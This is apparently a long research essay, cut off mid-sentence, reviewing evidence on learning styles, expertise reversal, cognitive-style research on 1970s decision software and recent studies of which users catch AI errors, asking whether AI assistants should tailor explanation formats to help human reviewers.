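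The correlation may have little to do with students' preferred formats. Some questionnaires sold as style tests ask about study habits, and students with good habits get better grades however their teachers present the material. Hattie told EducationHQ that learning-styles researchers have moved away from testing whether matching instruction to a student's style helps, and towards studying correlations like this one.

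**Style tests may measure skill.** Someone who prefers reading to listening may just be a good reader. The researchers in the fractions experiment sorted fourth-graders with the Group Embedded Figures Test, which asks people to find a simple shape inside a complex one. Pashler and colleagues treat the test as a measure of ability, while other researchers use it to measure a cognitive style called field independence. A crossover between groups sorted by such a test would still be useful to a teacher, but it would not show that style was responsible.

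**The experiments are small and of uneven quality.** More than half of the 21 had 61 participants or fewer, and most lasted a single session. Only five met the quality standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US body that reviews education research, and most of the experiments that found a crossover did not meet them. Study quality did not significantly predict the size of the effect, but with so few studies a real relationship would be easy to miss. The results varied so much that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about −1.4 to 2.

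In 85% of the studies, the experimenters also excluded some participants because their scores did not put them clearly in one group. One study kept 42 of 223 students. An assistant would also have to serve the people in the middle, who would probably benefit less from tailoring.

**Believing that materials match can raise scores.** In 2015, Moser and Zumbach gave students fake test results that labelled them visualisers or verbalisers. Students scored higher with materials that matched the false label, but materials that matched their real test results gave no benefit. In most of the 21 experiments, participants reported their preferences shortly before the lesson, so a similar effect could account for part of the 0.31. Trials of AI assistants could control for this by telling some users that the assistant fits them when it does not.

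The evidence does not justify matching the format of a lesson to a person's preferred style, though it does not refute every possible version of the idea. Pashler and colleagues stress that researchers have never properly tested many of the proposed styles, and one review had counted 71 different schemes. Sorting students takes time, and the Education Endowment Foundation warns that labelling them as a particular kind of learner is likely to undermine their belief that they can succeed through effort.

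### Matching help to what people already know

The expertise reversal effect has stronger support. Guidance that helps novices is less useful to people who already know the subject, and can even make them learn less. *The influence of the order and congruency* classifies this effect as an aptitude-treatment interaction, with prior knowledge as the aptitude.

The usual explanation is that attention and short-term memory are limited. To a novice, every element of a problem is new, so a step-by-step explanation saves her from organising them all herself. An expert has already organised them in long-term memory, but she still has to read the explanation and fit it to what she knows. *Rethinking pre-training*, a 2025 paper, describes how this redundant detail can overload an expert instead of helping her.

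*The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports an experiment that tested this with 93 students and a computer program about statistics. The researchers made some students "experts" by giving them an introductory text with extra examples and illustrations. The program then gave explanations to half of all the students. The explanations had opposite effects on the "experts" and the other students in a test of transfer, which asks students to apply what they learned to new problems, but not in a test of retention.

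The researchers assigned the extra knowledge at random, so greater intelligence among the experts cannot explain the result. But these "experts" were students who had read a better introduction, so they were hardly experts in the ordinary sense.

The latest meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod in 2025, pooled 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports the two main results:

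| Learners | Effect of high support, compared with low support |
|---|---|
| Low prior knowledge | d = 0.505 |
| High prior knowledge | d = −0.428 |

The better level of support differs between students with low and high knowledge, a pattern called a crossover. In a class with equal numbers of each, giving everyone high support is only about 0.04 standard deviations better on average than giving everyone low support. Matching support to knowledge is better than high support for everyone by about 0.21 standard deviations, and better than low support for everyone by about 0.25. Sorting errors would reduce these gains. If a fifth of the students were in the wrong group, the gain over high support for everyone would fall from 0.21 to about 0.12.

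Sorting learners by knowledge is difficult because there is no natural cut-off. The effect is strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few studies have tested young children.

Individual experiments often find that guidance stops helping more advanced learners, but not that it harms them. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) recounts a coordinate-geometry experiment in which novices learned more from worked examples than from practice, while the difference was not significant for more advanced students. This result is a reason to give everyone worked examples, unless reading them takes time that advanced students could use better.

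*Investigating the Impact and Student Perceptions of Guided Parsons Problems* (2025) tested exercises in a logic tutor in which students arrange the jumbled steps of a proof, with guidance. Among students with low pretest scores, the exercises raised accuracy in applying logical rules on the final test from 66.7 to 79.1. Among students with high pretest scores, accuracy was about the same with or without the exercises (80.5 and 78.5), perhaps because they had little room to improve.

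But on end-of-level tests, the stronger students wrote shorter proofs after the guided exercises (9.7 steps instead of 11.5), while the weaker students wrote longer ones (11.6 instead of 9.7). So a designer who wanted accurate proofs would give the guidance to different students than one who wanted short proofs.

Learners need prior knowledge to use some kinds of help. In *Training for Coherence Formation When Learning From Text and Picture*, researchers taught students how to combine a text with its illustration. On the recall test, the training helped only students who knew enough about the subject, and it had no effect on the others or even hindered them. A rule of giving novices more help would therefore have failed here.

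Even so, what a learner knows is a more promising basis for tailoring than style. It bears directly on what the learner needs next, and a teacher can measure it with questions about the subject. In *Meta-analysis of Academic Interventions Derived from Neuropsychological Data*, Burns, Petersen-Brown and colleagues (2016) similarly find that, for struggling students, the evidence favours choosing an intervention based on direct measures of an academic skill, such as reading fluency, over tests of general cognitive functioning.

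### What learners think they have learned

If matching by style does so little, it may be popular partly because people are poor judges of what helps them learn. Pashler and colleagues describe many experiments in which people who studied under worse conditions predicted higher scores for themselves than people who studied under better ones.

Students improve quickly when they practise one type of problem many times in a row, and more slowly when they mix different types or spread practice over several days. But the slower methods often lead to better memory later and more success on new problems, so a student who judges by her progress during the lesson will often choose the wrong one. Pashler and his co-authors add that a text can also feel easy or familiar for reasons unrelated to how well the reader understands it.

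In Massa and Mayer's research, questionnaires about preferring words or pictures predicted which kind of help students chose during the electronics lesson, but matching the help to those preferences did not raise their scores. An AI product that adapts to users' clicks could similarly learn accurately which format people choose, then wrongly treat those choices as evidence of what works for them.

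The University of Michigan's *Roundup on Research* warns that students' satisfaction with a class and their own accounts of their success are generally inaccurate measures of learning. It adds that style preferences can vary with the topic and change over time.

The findings about practice and familiar texts concern conditions that feel easy to people in general, so they are only indirect evidence about a format that feels easy because it suits one person. An experimenter could test the effect of such a format directly by asking students to predict their test scores after matched and mismatched lessons. If matching raised the predictions but left the scores unchanged, it would be producing the false confidence described in the processing-fluency argument.

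### From learning to catching errors

Teaching experiments and human oversight differ most in what counts as success. A lesson is supposed to be correct, so a student succeeds by coming to believe it, but a reviewer has to reject an AI's explanation when it is wrong. A format that makes explanations easier to absorb could therefore help people learn from correct material and also lead them to accept more errors. The same limitation applies to the benefit of high support for novices (d = 0.505), who have the most to gain from a correct explanation but also the least knowledge for recognising a wrong one.

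Experts face a different danger, because detail they do not need for learning may be essential for checking. An experienced reviewer of robot plans does not need to be told why hot pans are dangerous, but she may need to see every step to notice that the robot will put one within a child's reach. If an assistant applied the expertise reversal effect by showing her only a verdict, it could leave out the evidence of its own mistake.

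The negative findings on style don't fully apply to oversight either. Students are usually tested after the lesson, whereas a reviewer can look at the explanation while she decides. A flow chart could help her check a plan faster even if it did nothing for her memory. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support part of this idea, but not the part about individual style.

The crossover test itself does carry over, provided that researchers apply it separately to joint accuracy and to the catch rate. In this invented example, the AI is right 80% of the time:

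| Reviewer and format | Accuracy when the AI is right | Catch rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pictures, gets charts | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Prefers pictures, gets text | 85% | 55% | 79% |
| Prefers text, gets charts | 85% | 50% | 78% |
| Prefers text, gets text | 95% | 35% | 83% |

Both groups have higher joint accuracy with their preferred format, so matching passes the crossover test. But the share of errors they catch is 15 percentage points lower with that format. An experimenter who reported only joint accuracy would recommend the format that is worse for oversight.

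*AI-driven adaptive training for utility employees*, a 2026 field experiment, sets out two opposing predictions. Newer employees might gain most from adaptive training, because generative AI has tended to help less skilled workers most. Or experienced employees might, because the training lets them skip material they already know. Both predictions are about how much employees learn, not about which group would notice a wrong answer.

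Measuring a crossover in the catch rate would take a large experiment. Suppose that charts raise one group's catch rate by 5 points and lower the other's by 5. Suppose also that each person judges 20 AI errors in one format and catches about half, and that people's underlying catch rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. The experiment would need roughly 440 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction, about seven times as many as a typical learning-styles experiment. Experiments with deliberately mismatched AI help, or with personalised hints in a tutoring system, come closer to this design than classroom studies do, but researchers would still need to plant enough errors in them.

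## Early experiments fitting decision software to managers' thinking styles

In the 1970s, business-school researchers tried to fit software to its users' ways of thinking. Companies were installing management information systems, which turn a firm's records into reports for managers, and decision support systems, which also let managers compare options with a computer model. Getting managers to use these systems was harder than the designers had expected. One explanation was that the systems suited their builders better than their users. By 1979, according to the review *Individual Differences and MIS Success*, researchers had studied differences between users far more than any other possible influence on whether a system succeeded.

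### Sorting managers into analytic and heuristic

Many researchers divided managers into "analytic" ones, who work through a problem by an explicit method, and "heuristic" ones, who rely more on feel and rules of thumb. Keen (1974), in *Cognitive Style & the Problem-Solving Process*, similarly distinguished "systematic" from "intuitive" thinkers. Systematic thinkers plan a method first and defend their answer by pointing to the method, while intuitive thinkers keep the whole problem in mind, jump between steps and defend their answer by how well everything fits together. An intuitive manager asked to forecast fashions in men's shirts might leaf through old catalogues and think about his own shopping before deciding what the question was.

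Keen believed that management scientists were mostly systematic thinkers who built systems of little use to intuitive managers. In 1973, Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff had similarly suggested, without experimental data, that designers mistake their own psychological type for their clients'. Keen advised managers to learn their own style and use information systems to amplify it.

Yet he also advised them to choose human assistants who complement their style. In his account of a good team, the systematic member makes the plan and the intuitive member tests it by imagining how it would play out. An AI assistant is both software and an adviser, so these two recommendations now conflict, and the one about human assistants is closer to what oversight requires.

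To measure style, Keen used four pencil-and-paper tests of five to eight minutes each. Two required systematic thinking and two required intuitive thinking, and a person's style depended on how the points were split between the pairs. Three of his examples show how this works:

| Person | Points on systematic tests | Points on intuitive tests | Share from systematic tests | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
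| A | 15 | 5 | 75% | Systematic |
| D | 14 | 11 | 56% | None |
| F | 2 | 8 | 20% | Intuitive |

F counts as intuitive although D did better on the intuitive tests. The label describes only F's *relative* strength, so a designer could not infer from it that F would use an "intuitive" system better than D would.

About 70% of the MBA students and middle managers whom Keen tested had a definite style (40% systematic, 30% intuitive), though he acknowledged that any cut-off is partly arbitrary. He thought the others, whom he called "switchers", adapted their approach to the problem, so a designer would have no fixed style to match software to.

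Other researchers used different tests and disagreed about what the tests measured. *On the Validity of the Analytic-Heuristic Instrument Utilized in “The Minnesota Experiments”* recounts one dispute over the "Minnesota experiments", a series of studies of information systems. A critic objected that the style test in those studies did not cover the whole analytic-heuristic dimension.

### Acceptance as the measure of success

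Much of this research aimed to get managers to accept advice. A 1970 laboratory experiment, *The Effectiveness of the Cognitive-Style Constraint in Implementing Operations Research Proposals*, tested how differences in thinking style between a researcher and a manager affect whether the manager carries out the researcher's recommendations. In 1973, *Cognitive Style and the Acceptance of Management Science Recommendations* added the style of the written report as a factor, in identical trials with graduate students and practising managers. In 1977, *Cognitive and Personality Tests for the Design of Management Information Systems* proposed testing users for cognitive style, resistance to change and stress tolerance so that changes to a system would go more smoothly.

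Acceptance is a reasonable goal if the advice is good, but it does not measure oversight, and neither does the rate at which people follow an AI.

In his own main experiment, Keen studied how people think and what they enjoy. He analysed 19 students with strongly intuitive or systematic thinking styles, each of whom chose five problems from a menu of 16. Six of the 11 intuitive students chose to decipher a coded message, and all six rated it among the two problems they enjoyed most. Three of the eight systematic students also chose it, but none of the three rated it that highly. This is some evidence that the tests of thinking style picked up a real difference between people, at least at the extremes. But most of the problems were open-ended, and many had no definite answer, so the experiment could provide little evidence on whether people are more accurate when a problem or tool fits their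 style.

### One task, five reports

A much larger experiment did measure accuracy. Lusk and Kersnick published it in 1979 as *The Effect of Cognitive Style and Report Format on Task Performance*. They gave 403 people the Embedded Figures Test, a hidden-shape test like the one in the fractions experiment, and classed them as high or low analytic by their scores. Everyone then looked at five reports of the same information and ranked them by how difficult they expected each to be to use:

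1. the raw data
2. a table of percentages
3. a histogram of the raw data
4. a cumulative graph of the raw data
5. a cumulative graph of the percentages

Finally, each person answered 20 questions using one of the reports.

High and low analytics both ranked the reports from easiest to hardest in the order shown above, and their performance followed the same order. Both groups did best with the raw data and worst with the cumulative graph of percentages. The high analytics outperformed the low analytics with every report.

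So there was no crossover interaction, and a company would have done better to give everyone the raw data than to give either group graphs. The high analytics' consistent advantage also looks like a difference in ability, which is how Pashler and colleagues interpret this kind of result in research on teaching.

Lusk and Kersnick concluded that people can tell which reports will cause them trouble, and that choosing the report that seems least complex is probably a sound rule. This is more encouraging than the evidence on learners, who often misjudge what helps them. But the two groups agreed about the reports, so the experiment does not show that someone with an unusual preference would be right to follow it. The experiment also used only one task, and a graph might have worked best if the questions had been different.

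A smaller study, Thomas's *Management Information Systems Design Implications* (1987), compared more formats. Thomas gave graduate students at a US Air Force institute seven versions of a problem that differed only in their numbers and in how they presented the data. He sorted the students with the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a personality questionnaire based on Carl Jung's theory of types. He found no statistically significant relationship between personality type and presentation format. He thought trends in the data suggested one, but his sample was too small to settle the question.

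### Huber's case against style, and Robey's reply

By 1980, the field's own researchers were worried about its theory and methods. In *A Critique of Cognitive Styles Theory and Research*, Taylor and Benbasat (1980) criticized the field for poorly formulated theory, many inadequately validated tests, and faulty research designs. They still believed that style affects how people use information, and they suggested ways to improve the research. In *Cognitive Style Research*, Keen and Bronsema (1981) proposed that all researchers use the Myers-Briggs questionnaire so that their findings could build on one another.

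In *Cognitive Style as a Basis for MIS and DSS Designs: Much Ado About Nothing?* (1983), George Huber concluded from the literature and from broader issues in system design that existing research on cognitive style was an unsatisfactory basis for practical design guidelines, and that further research was unlikely to provide a satisfactory one. He advised managers to be sceptical of anyone who wanted to design a system around a pencil-and-paper test of style, and asked researchers interested in system design whether studying style was a wise use of their resources.

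The first conclusion is hard to dispute. A usable guideline would have to specify which format helps people with a certain score on a certain test do better at a certain task. Lusk and Kersnick had a large sample and found no reason to treat the two groups differently.

The second claim is a forecast, so it is more open to challenge. A single agreed test would have made studies easier to compare, as Keen and Bronsema hoped, but designers would still not have known whether to amplify a manager's style or compensate for it. As with need for cognition, the same score can justify opposite designs, depending on what the system is for.

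Daniel Robey replied in the same journal that year with *Cognitive Style and DSS Design*. He accepted that research on style had not produced a satisfactory basis for design guidelines and never would, but he thought awareness of style could be valuable when developing a system. Keen's complaint about designers suggests how this might work in practice. A systematic designer who knows that other people reason differently may ask users how they work instead of building something that suits only himself, and he can do so without testing or sorting anyone.

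### Training and involvement matter more

*Revisiting DSS Implementation Research* (Alavi and Joachimsthaler, 1992) is a meta-analysis of 144 findings from 33 studies of how companies introduced decision support systems. Users' involvement, training and experience mattered more to success than psychological factors did, and could improve it by as much as 30%.

In another meta-analysis, *Factors affecting the success of management support systems*, Gelderman (1995) found correlations above 0.3 between a system's success and several factors, including user training, management support and good documentation. A third meta-analysis, *Thinking Styles and Decision Making* by Phillips, Fletcher and colleagues, pooled 89 samples with 17,704 participants and found a correlation of only 0.11 between a reflective thinking style and better decisions. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation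 in an outcome and one of 0.11 for about 1%, but the comparison is loose because the two studies measured different outcomes. Neither figure measures the benefit of matching a system to a person's style.

Gelderman's findings also give reasons to discount the larger number. Effects were smaller in laboratory studies than in the field, and correlations were larger with users' satisfaction than with how much they used the system. Feeling involved also mattered more than objectively measured involvement. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore be goodwill towards the system, and satisfied users are not necessarily careful. The meta-analyses give a company with a limited budget better evidence for training its reviewers than for testing their cognitive style, but it would still need to check that the training raises the catch rate.

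### Fitting the display to the task

In 1991, Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory to explain why experiments comparing graphs with tables had produced conflicting results. The theory matches the display to the *task*. Tables suit "symbolic" tasks, which need exact values, and graphs suit "spatial" tasks, which need relationships such as trends. For example, given a year of deposits and withdrawals from a bank account, someone would naturally use a table to find how much was deposited in May and a graph to see whether the balance between deposits and withdrawals was getting worse.

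The theory also explains why a mismatch should hurt performance. A person solves a problem by building a mental representation of it from the display and the question. If the two call for the same kind of thinking, the person has "no need to transform the mental representation" (Vessey, quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*). With a mismatch, the person has to do extra work, such as estimating an exact value from the height of a line on a graph, and can make mistakes.

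Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested the theory on 128 MBA students. The materials, reproduced in *Decision making with visualizations*, showed bank deposits and withdrawals like those in the example above. Students did markedly better on symbolic tasks when the display matched the task. Matching the display to a student's own problem-solving skills helped further, but the added effect was small by comparison. Students generally preferred tables to graphs. Vessey and Galletta concluded that giving individual managers the displays they want would make little difference to how well they solve problems.

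Contrary to the theory, students answered spatial questions more accurately with tables than with graphs, although the results for speed fitted its predictions better. The theory is therefore a better guide to when people need a table than to when they need a graph. The tasks were simple look-up questions about correct data, so they didn't test whether students would notice an error in the display.

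Cognitive fit theory suggests that the best format for the robot-plan reviewer depends on which error she is looking for. To notice that the robot will pick up a pan before turning off the hob, she needs to see the order of the steps, which a flow chart shows well. To notice that the plan heats oil to 260°C instead of 160°C, she needs the exact figure next to the permitted range. An assistant that always draws flow charts because she likes pictures might help her catch the first error but miss the second. An assistant that switched format to suit each type of check would be adaptive, but it could use the same rule for every reviewer.

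### What cheap adaptation changes

When Huber was writing, fitting a system to its users' styles meant programming several versions and testing every user, including each new manager who took over. A modern assistant can turn a table into a chart in seconds. It can also adapt to what the user does, without the kind of questionnaire that Huber warned managers about. The practical objections to tailoring are therefore much weaker now.

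Research on the subject is also easier now. A company can randomly assign formats to thousands of users, whereas Thomas struggled to draw conclusions from one group of students. *Research issues of internet-integrated cognitive style* (2012) argued for reviving the field partly because so much decision-making had moved online, though it conceded that interest had faded for "lack of usable results". But the move online does not by itself make cognitive style useful to measure. *Dispositional factors in internet use* (McElroy, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2007) found that personality helped to predict how people used the internet and cognitive style did not.

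Even when software can easily adapt to its users, designers still have to choose whether it should amplify their habits or compensate for them. If software infers from a reviewer's scrolling that she skips figures, it could either hide them or highlight them. Optimising for satisfaction or acceptance settles the choice by default, and the software will tend to hide the figures if that keeps her happy.

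A more ambitious approach would ignore thinking style and learn directly which format helps each person catch errors, but this would take a lot of data. Suppose a reviewer catches about half of the AI's errors, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two formats. She would have to review about 390 wrong outputs in each format. If the AI is right 95% of the time, that means reviewing some 15,600 outputs in total, which is more than a year's work at 50 a day. The company would also have to find out which outputs were wrong. Every output shows whether she accepted the AI's answer, but only the one in 20 that is wrong shows whether she catches errors, so the software would collect evidence about acceptance 20 times as fast.

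Planting errors and pooling data from many reviewers would both speed this up. But to tailor the assistant using pooled data, the company would need a characteristic that predicts which format helps a reviewer catch more errors. Research on cognitive style in the 1970s did not find one.

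## Which users catch an AI's errors when everyone gets the same assistant

Since the research on managers, other researchers have looked for traits that separate people who catch an AI's errors from people who miss them. They usually give participants a questionnaire about how they think, then record how participants respond to the AI's advice. Need for cognition is the most studied trait. The results conflict, and most of the effects are small.

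### What a trait can predict

In these studies, researchers measure a trait but do not use it to decide which assistant a person gets. They then compare how people with high and low scores rely on the same assistant. Suppose the robotics company does this and finds that reviewers with low need for cognition catch 40% of the AI's errors, while reviewers with high need for cognition catch 60%. In this invented example, it then considers two aids:

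| | Catch rate, low scorers | Catch rate, high scorers | Sensible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard assistant | 40% | 60% | |
| With aid A | 55% | 75% | Give it to everyone |
| With aid B | 55% | 50% | Give it only to low scorers |

The 20-point gap with the standard assistant is the same in both cases, but only aid B produces the crossover that makes tailoring worthwhile. So a trait that predicts over-reliance makes tailoring plausible, but showing that tailoring works requires an experiment that gives the aid to both groups. If aid A is slow or expensive, the gap may still help the company decide who should get it first.

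The trait may also not cause the gap. Researchers can randomly assign assistants but not personalities, and people who score high on the trait may be more intelligent or know more about the task.

### Cognitive forcing in 2021

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where a checklist or "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who might otherwise settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice before ChatGPT was released.

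They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two "simple" designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Three other designs used cognitive forcing:

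- participants had to click a button to see the suggestion
- participants gave their own answer first and could then revise it
- participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion

Buçinca and her co-authors also split participants at the median score on a four-item need-for-cognition questionnaire. Each cell below gives the result with simple designs, then with cognitive forcing:

| | Everyone | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
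|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong (catch rate) | 8% → 27% | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Copied the AI's wrong ingredient (over-reliance) | 64% → 48% | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Right ingredient on all questions (joint accuracy) | 56% → 57% | 66% → 68% | 45% → 44% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.78 → 3.62 | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the catch rate. But participants without any AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the questions the AI got wrong, so forcing reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy that the AI's advice had caused.

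Joint accuracy hardly changed. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the figures imply that participants' accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which offset most of their improvement when it was wrong.

With simple designs, people with a high need for cognition caught the AI's errors at almost the same rate as people with a low need for cognition. The high scorers copied more of the AI's mistakes, while the low scorers more often picked a different wrong ingredient. The high scorers did better overall because of the questions the AI got right. The usual summary, that forcing helps people with a high need for cognition more, therefore oversimplifies the comparison.

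Forcing raised the catch rate by 21 points for high scorers and 17 points for low scorers. These gains differ by 4 points, with a standard error of about 8 if the four estimates are treated as independent. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, the gains were 9 points and 3 points, and only the first was statistically significant. But Buçinca and colleagues tested each group separately, and significance in only one group does not establish that the groups differ. The 9-point and 3-point gains differ by only about one and a half standard errors.

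Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones. The high scorers, who say they enjoy thinking, also trusted and liked the forcing designs less, while the low scorers showed no significant difference. The high scorers may have felt they were already thinking enough, although they had copied 77% of the AI's mistakes without the forcing designs.

### Who surrenders to a chatbot

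In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Dolan (2026) reports three newer experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, in which people could consult or ignore a chatbot. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgement as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool, such as a calculator, to assist their own reasoning.

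In the first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory and 81 online attempted seven logic puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone, while others had a chatbot that the researchers secretly set to give the right answer on some puzzles and a confident wrong answer on the rest.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | about 46% |
| Chatbot gives the right answer | 71% |
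| Chatbot gives a wrong answer | about 31% |

These percentages include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. People opened it on more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed over 90% of the chatbot's correct answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. Access to it also raised their confidence, even when its advice was wrong.

By these figures, people would solve more puzzles with the chatbot than without it if it was right more than 37.5% of the time, because 0.375 × 71% + 0.625 × 31% = 46%. With a chatbot that was right 80% of the time, they would solve 63% of the puzzles. On the puzzles it got wrong, they would still solve 15 percentage points fewer than people working alone. Someone could therefore have good reason to use such a chatbot and still be poor at catching its errors.

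People with a higher need for cognition rejected wrong answers more often, as did people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People who trusted technology more accepted wrong answers more often. Dolan does not give the size of these differences.

The result for need for cognition differs from the one in the meal experiment, where high scorers were no better at catching errors with the simple designs. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone willing to think harder can find the mistake in a logic puzzle without outside information, but she can't work out the carbohydrates in an unfamiliar ingredient just by thinking. Intelligence may also account for part of the effect, since the puzzles resemble an intelligence test.

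Shaw and Nave also varied the working conditions. A 30-second limit on each puzzle lowered accuracy, but people still relied heavily on the chatbot. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but together they improved checking without anyone sorting people by personality. These participants still accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

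### People who leave decisions to others

People might over-rely on AI because they dislike making decisions. *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 810 volunteers from 69 countries. A questionnaire measured three habits: "vigilance" (searching carefully for information before deciding), "hypervigilance" (deciding in an anxious rush) and "buckpassing" (leaving decisions to someone else). A typical buckpassing item is "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me."

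Each volunteer judged whether ten statements about nutrition were facts or myths. They could answer immediately, open a verdict that ChatGPT had produced earlier, or open the verdict and then an explanation. The advice was wrong on four of the ten, and the instructions warned that it might not always be accurate.

Buckpassers did use the AI somewhat differently:

- People with high buckpassing scores opened the verdict on 33% of statements, compared with 25% for people with low scores.
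- Each extra point on the 12-point buckpassing scale went with 0.4 seconds less time on an explanation, out of an average of 14 seconds. Each point of vigilance went with about half a second more.
- About 20% of high scorers said they had relied on the AI most or all of the time, compared with 12% of low scorers.

Accuracy was 68% for high buckpassers and 71% for low ones, and did not differ significantly between decision styles. Mei and colleagues' results support the claim that buckpassers consult the AI slightly more and read its explanations slightly faster, but not their broader conclusion that buckpassers are more susceptible to an AI's misinformation. Reading for an extra second or two may not be enough to find a mistake.

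Self-rated knowledge of nutrition mattered more. People who rated their knowledge as average had about 1.8 times the odds of opening the verdict as people who rated it above average. In the same statistical model, moving from the bottom to the top of the buckpassing scale made about the same difference, but that estimate was not quite statistically significant. As in the teaching experiments, knowledge of the subject looks more useful to measure than a general habit of mind.

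When the AI was wrong, people who had opened its verdict judged only 23% of statements correctly, compared with 57% for people who had not. The bad advice probably caused some of this gap. But people chose when to open the verdict, and they may have done so for the statements they found hardest, so the gap does not measure how much the advice misled them.

### Need for cognition and the form of explanations

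*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence against sorting users by need for cognition. In the study, 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications with no AI, an AI verdict alone, or a verdict with one of four types of explanation. The AI was right on five of the eight. Everyone first practised on eight other applications and learned the right answers to those.

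People with a high need for cognition had 1.03 times the odds of a correct decision that low scorers had, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.85 to 1.25, although Cau and Spano had expected them to make better use of explanations. For someone who gets 60% of decisions right, that interval means doing between about four percentage points worse and five points better. Both groups found the task equally difficult and ranked the applicant's details as the most important part of the screen, followed by the explanation, then the AI's verdict and confidence. By contrast, high AI confidence more than tripled the odds that people would agree with the verdict.

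This is good evidence against a large difference in joint accuracy, but weaker evidence about the catch rate, because the analysis combined cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. One group could have followed the AI more in both, gaining accuracy when the AI was right and losing about as much when it was wrong.

Earlier findings are mixed. In research that Cau and Spano review, explanations of music recommendations made people with a low need for cognition more confident and people with a high need for cognition less confident, but a follow-up study with a different display found no such effect. Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition matters mainly when users have to do something extra, such as ask for an explanation or give their own answer first. That would fit the cognitive surrender experiments, where using the chatbot was optional. But in their own experiment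 on job applications, where people could request explanations, Cau and Spano found no difference by need for cognition in accuracy or over-reliance.

In 2024, Nimmo and colleagues also doubted that differences between users justify personalised explanations.

One result does point towards tailoring. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people in the loan and job experiments. They compared "local" explanations, which show how each detail of an application affected the verdict, with "model-centric" ones, which describe the rules the AI follows. They then looked at cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence:

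| Copied the AI's wrong verdict | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | about 28% | 11% |
| High need for cognition | 17% | about 24% |

This is a crossover interaction in over-reliance. Cau and Spano suggest that analytical users engage more deeply with a local explanation and then rationalise the AI's mistake. The high scorers who copied many wrong ingredients in the meal experiment may have done something similar.

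However, the result is based on only 133 decisions, or about 33 per cell if evenly spread, and the interaction was only just significant (p = 0.041). The regression coefficients also imply copying rates of 62% to 81% in the job task, so the percentages in the table cannot describe both tasks. The loan data come from the earlier study, so this is not an independent test. A company should see the crossover replicated in new data before it designs an assistant based on it.

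Researchers are also studying cognitive style again. In *Augmented or Overloaded?*, Das and George (2025) propose that the fit between a person's cognitive style and the structure of a task influences how much they rely on generative AI, and therefore how accurate their decisions are. Their preliminary findings suggest that both style and reliance affect performance. The proposal adds a person's cognitive style to cognitive fit theory, although matching displays to students' own skills added little in Vessey and Galletta's experiment.

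### How much a questionnaire could tell a designer

The studies used different tasks and measures, so their effects are only loosely comparable.

| Source | People | Trait | Difference between high and low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 199 | Need for cognition | Catch rate of 8% and 9% with simple designs, 29% and 26% with forcing |
| Dolan, on Shaw and Nave | 1,372 | Need for cognition, fluid intelligence | High scorers rejected wrong advice more often |
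| Mei and colleagues | 810 | Buckpassing | Opened the AI's verdict on 33% and 25% of statements, with no significant difference in accuracy |
| Cau and Spano, loan study | 288 | Need for cognition | Odds of a correct decision 1.03 times as high |
| Cau and Spano, reanalysis | 242 | Need for cognition | Direction depends on the type of explanation |

The largest set of experiments found that need for cognition helps people resist wrong advice, and the smaller ones may have missed a modest effect. But a modest effect is of little use for sorting individuals. Suppose that questionnaire scores have a correlation of 0.2 with people's catch rates, and that both are normally distributed. If a company gave extra help to the half of its reviewers with the lowest scores, only about 56% of them would be in the half with the lowest catch rates, compared with 50% if it chose reviewers at random.

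Changes that apply to everyone have had larger effects. Cognitive forcing raised the catch rate by 19 points in the meal experiment, and the bonus with feedback raised the rejection of wrong advice by 22 points. A company that wants its reviewers to catch more errors has better reason to try these first. To find out who needs more help, it can then measure each reviewer's catch rate with probe questions, a more direct measure than a personality score.

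### Aids that people like and aids that work

Companies could avoid questionnaires by letting users choose their own aids, but this works only if users like the aids that help them catch errors. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested several prompts in AI-assisted writing, where the user has to judge a long draft instead of a single verdict.

In their online experiment, 214 people each reviewed five pieces of AI work, such as a summary of a news article. Each consisted of a step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans had a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. After a first look, participants got one of four treatments:

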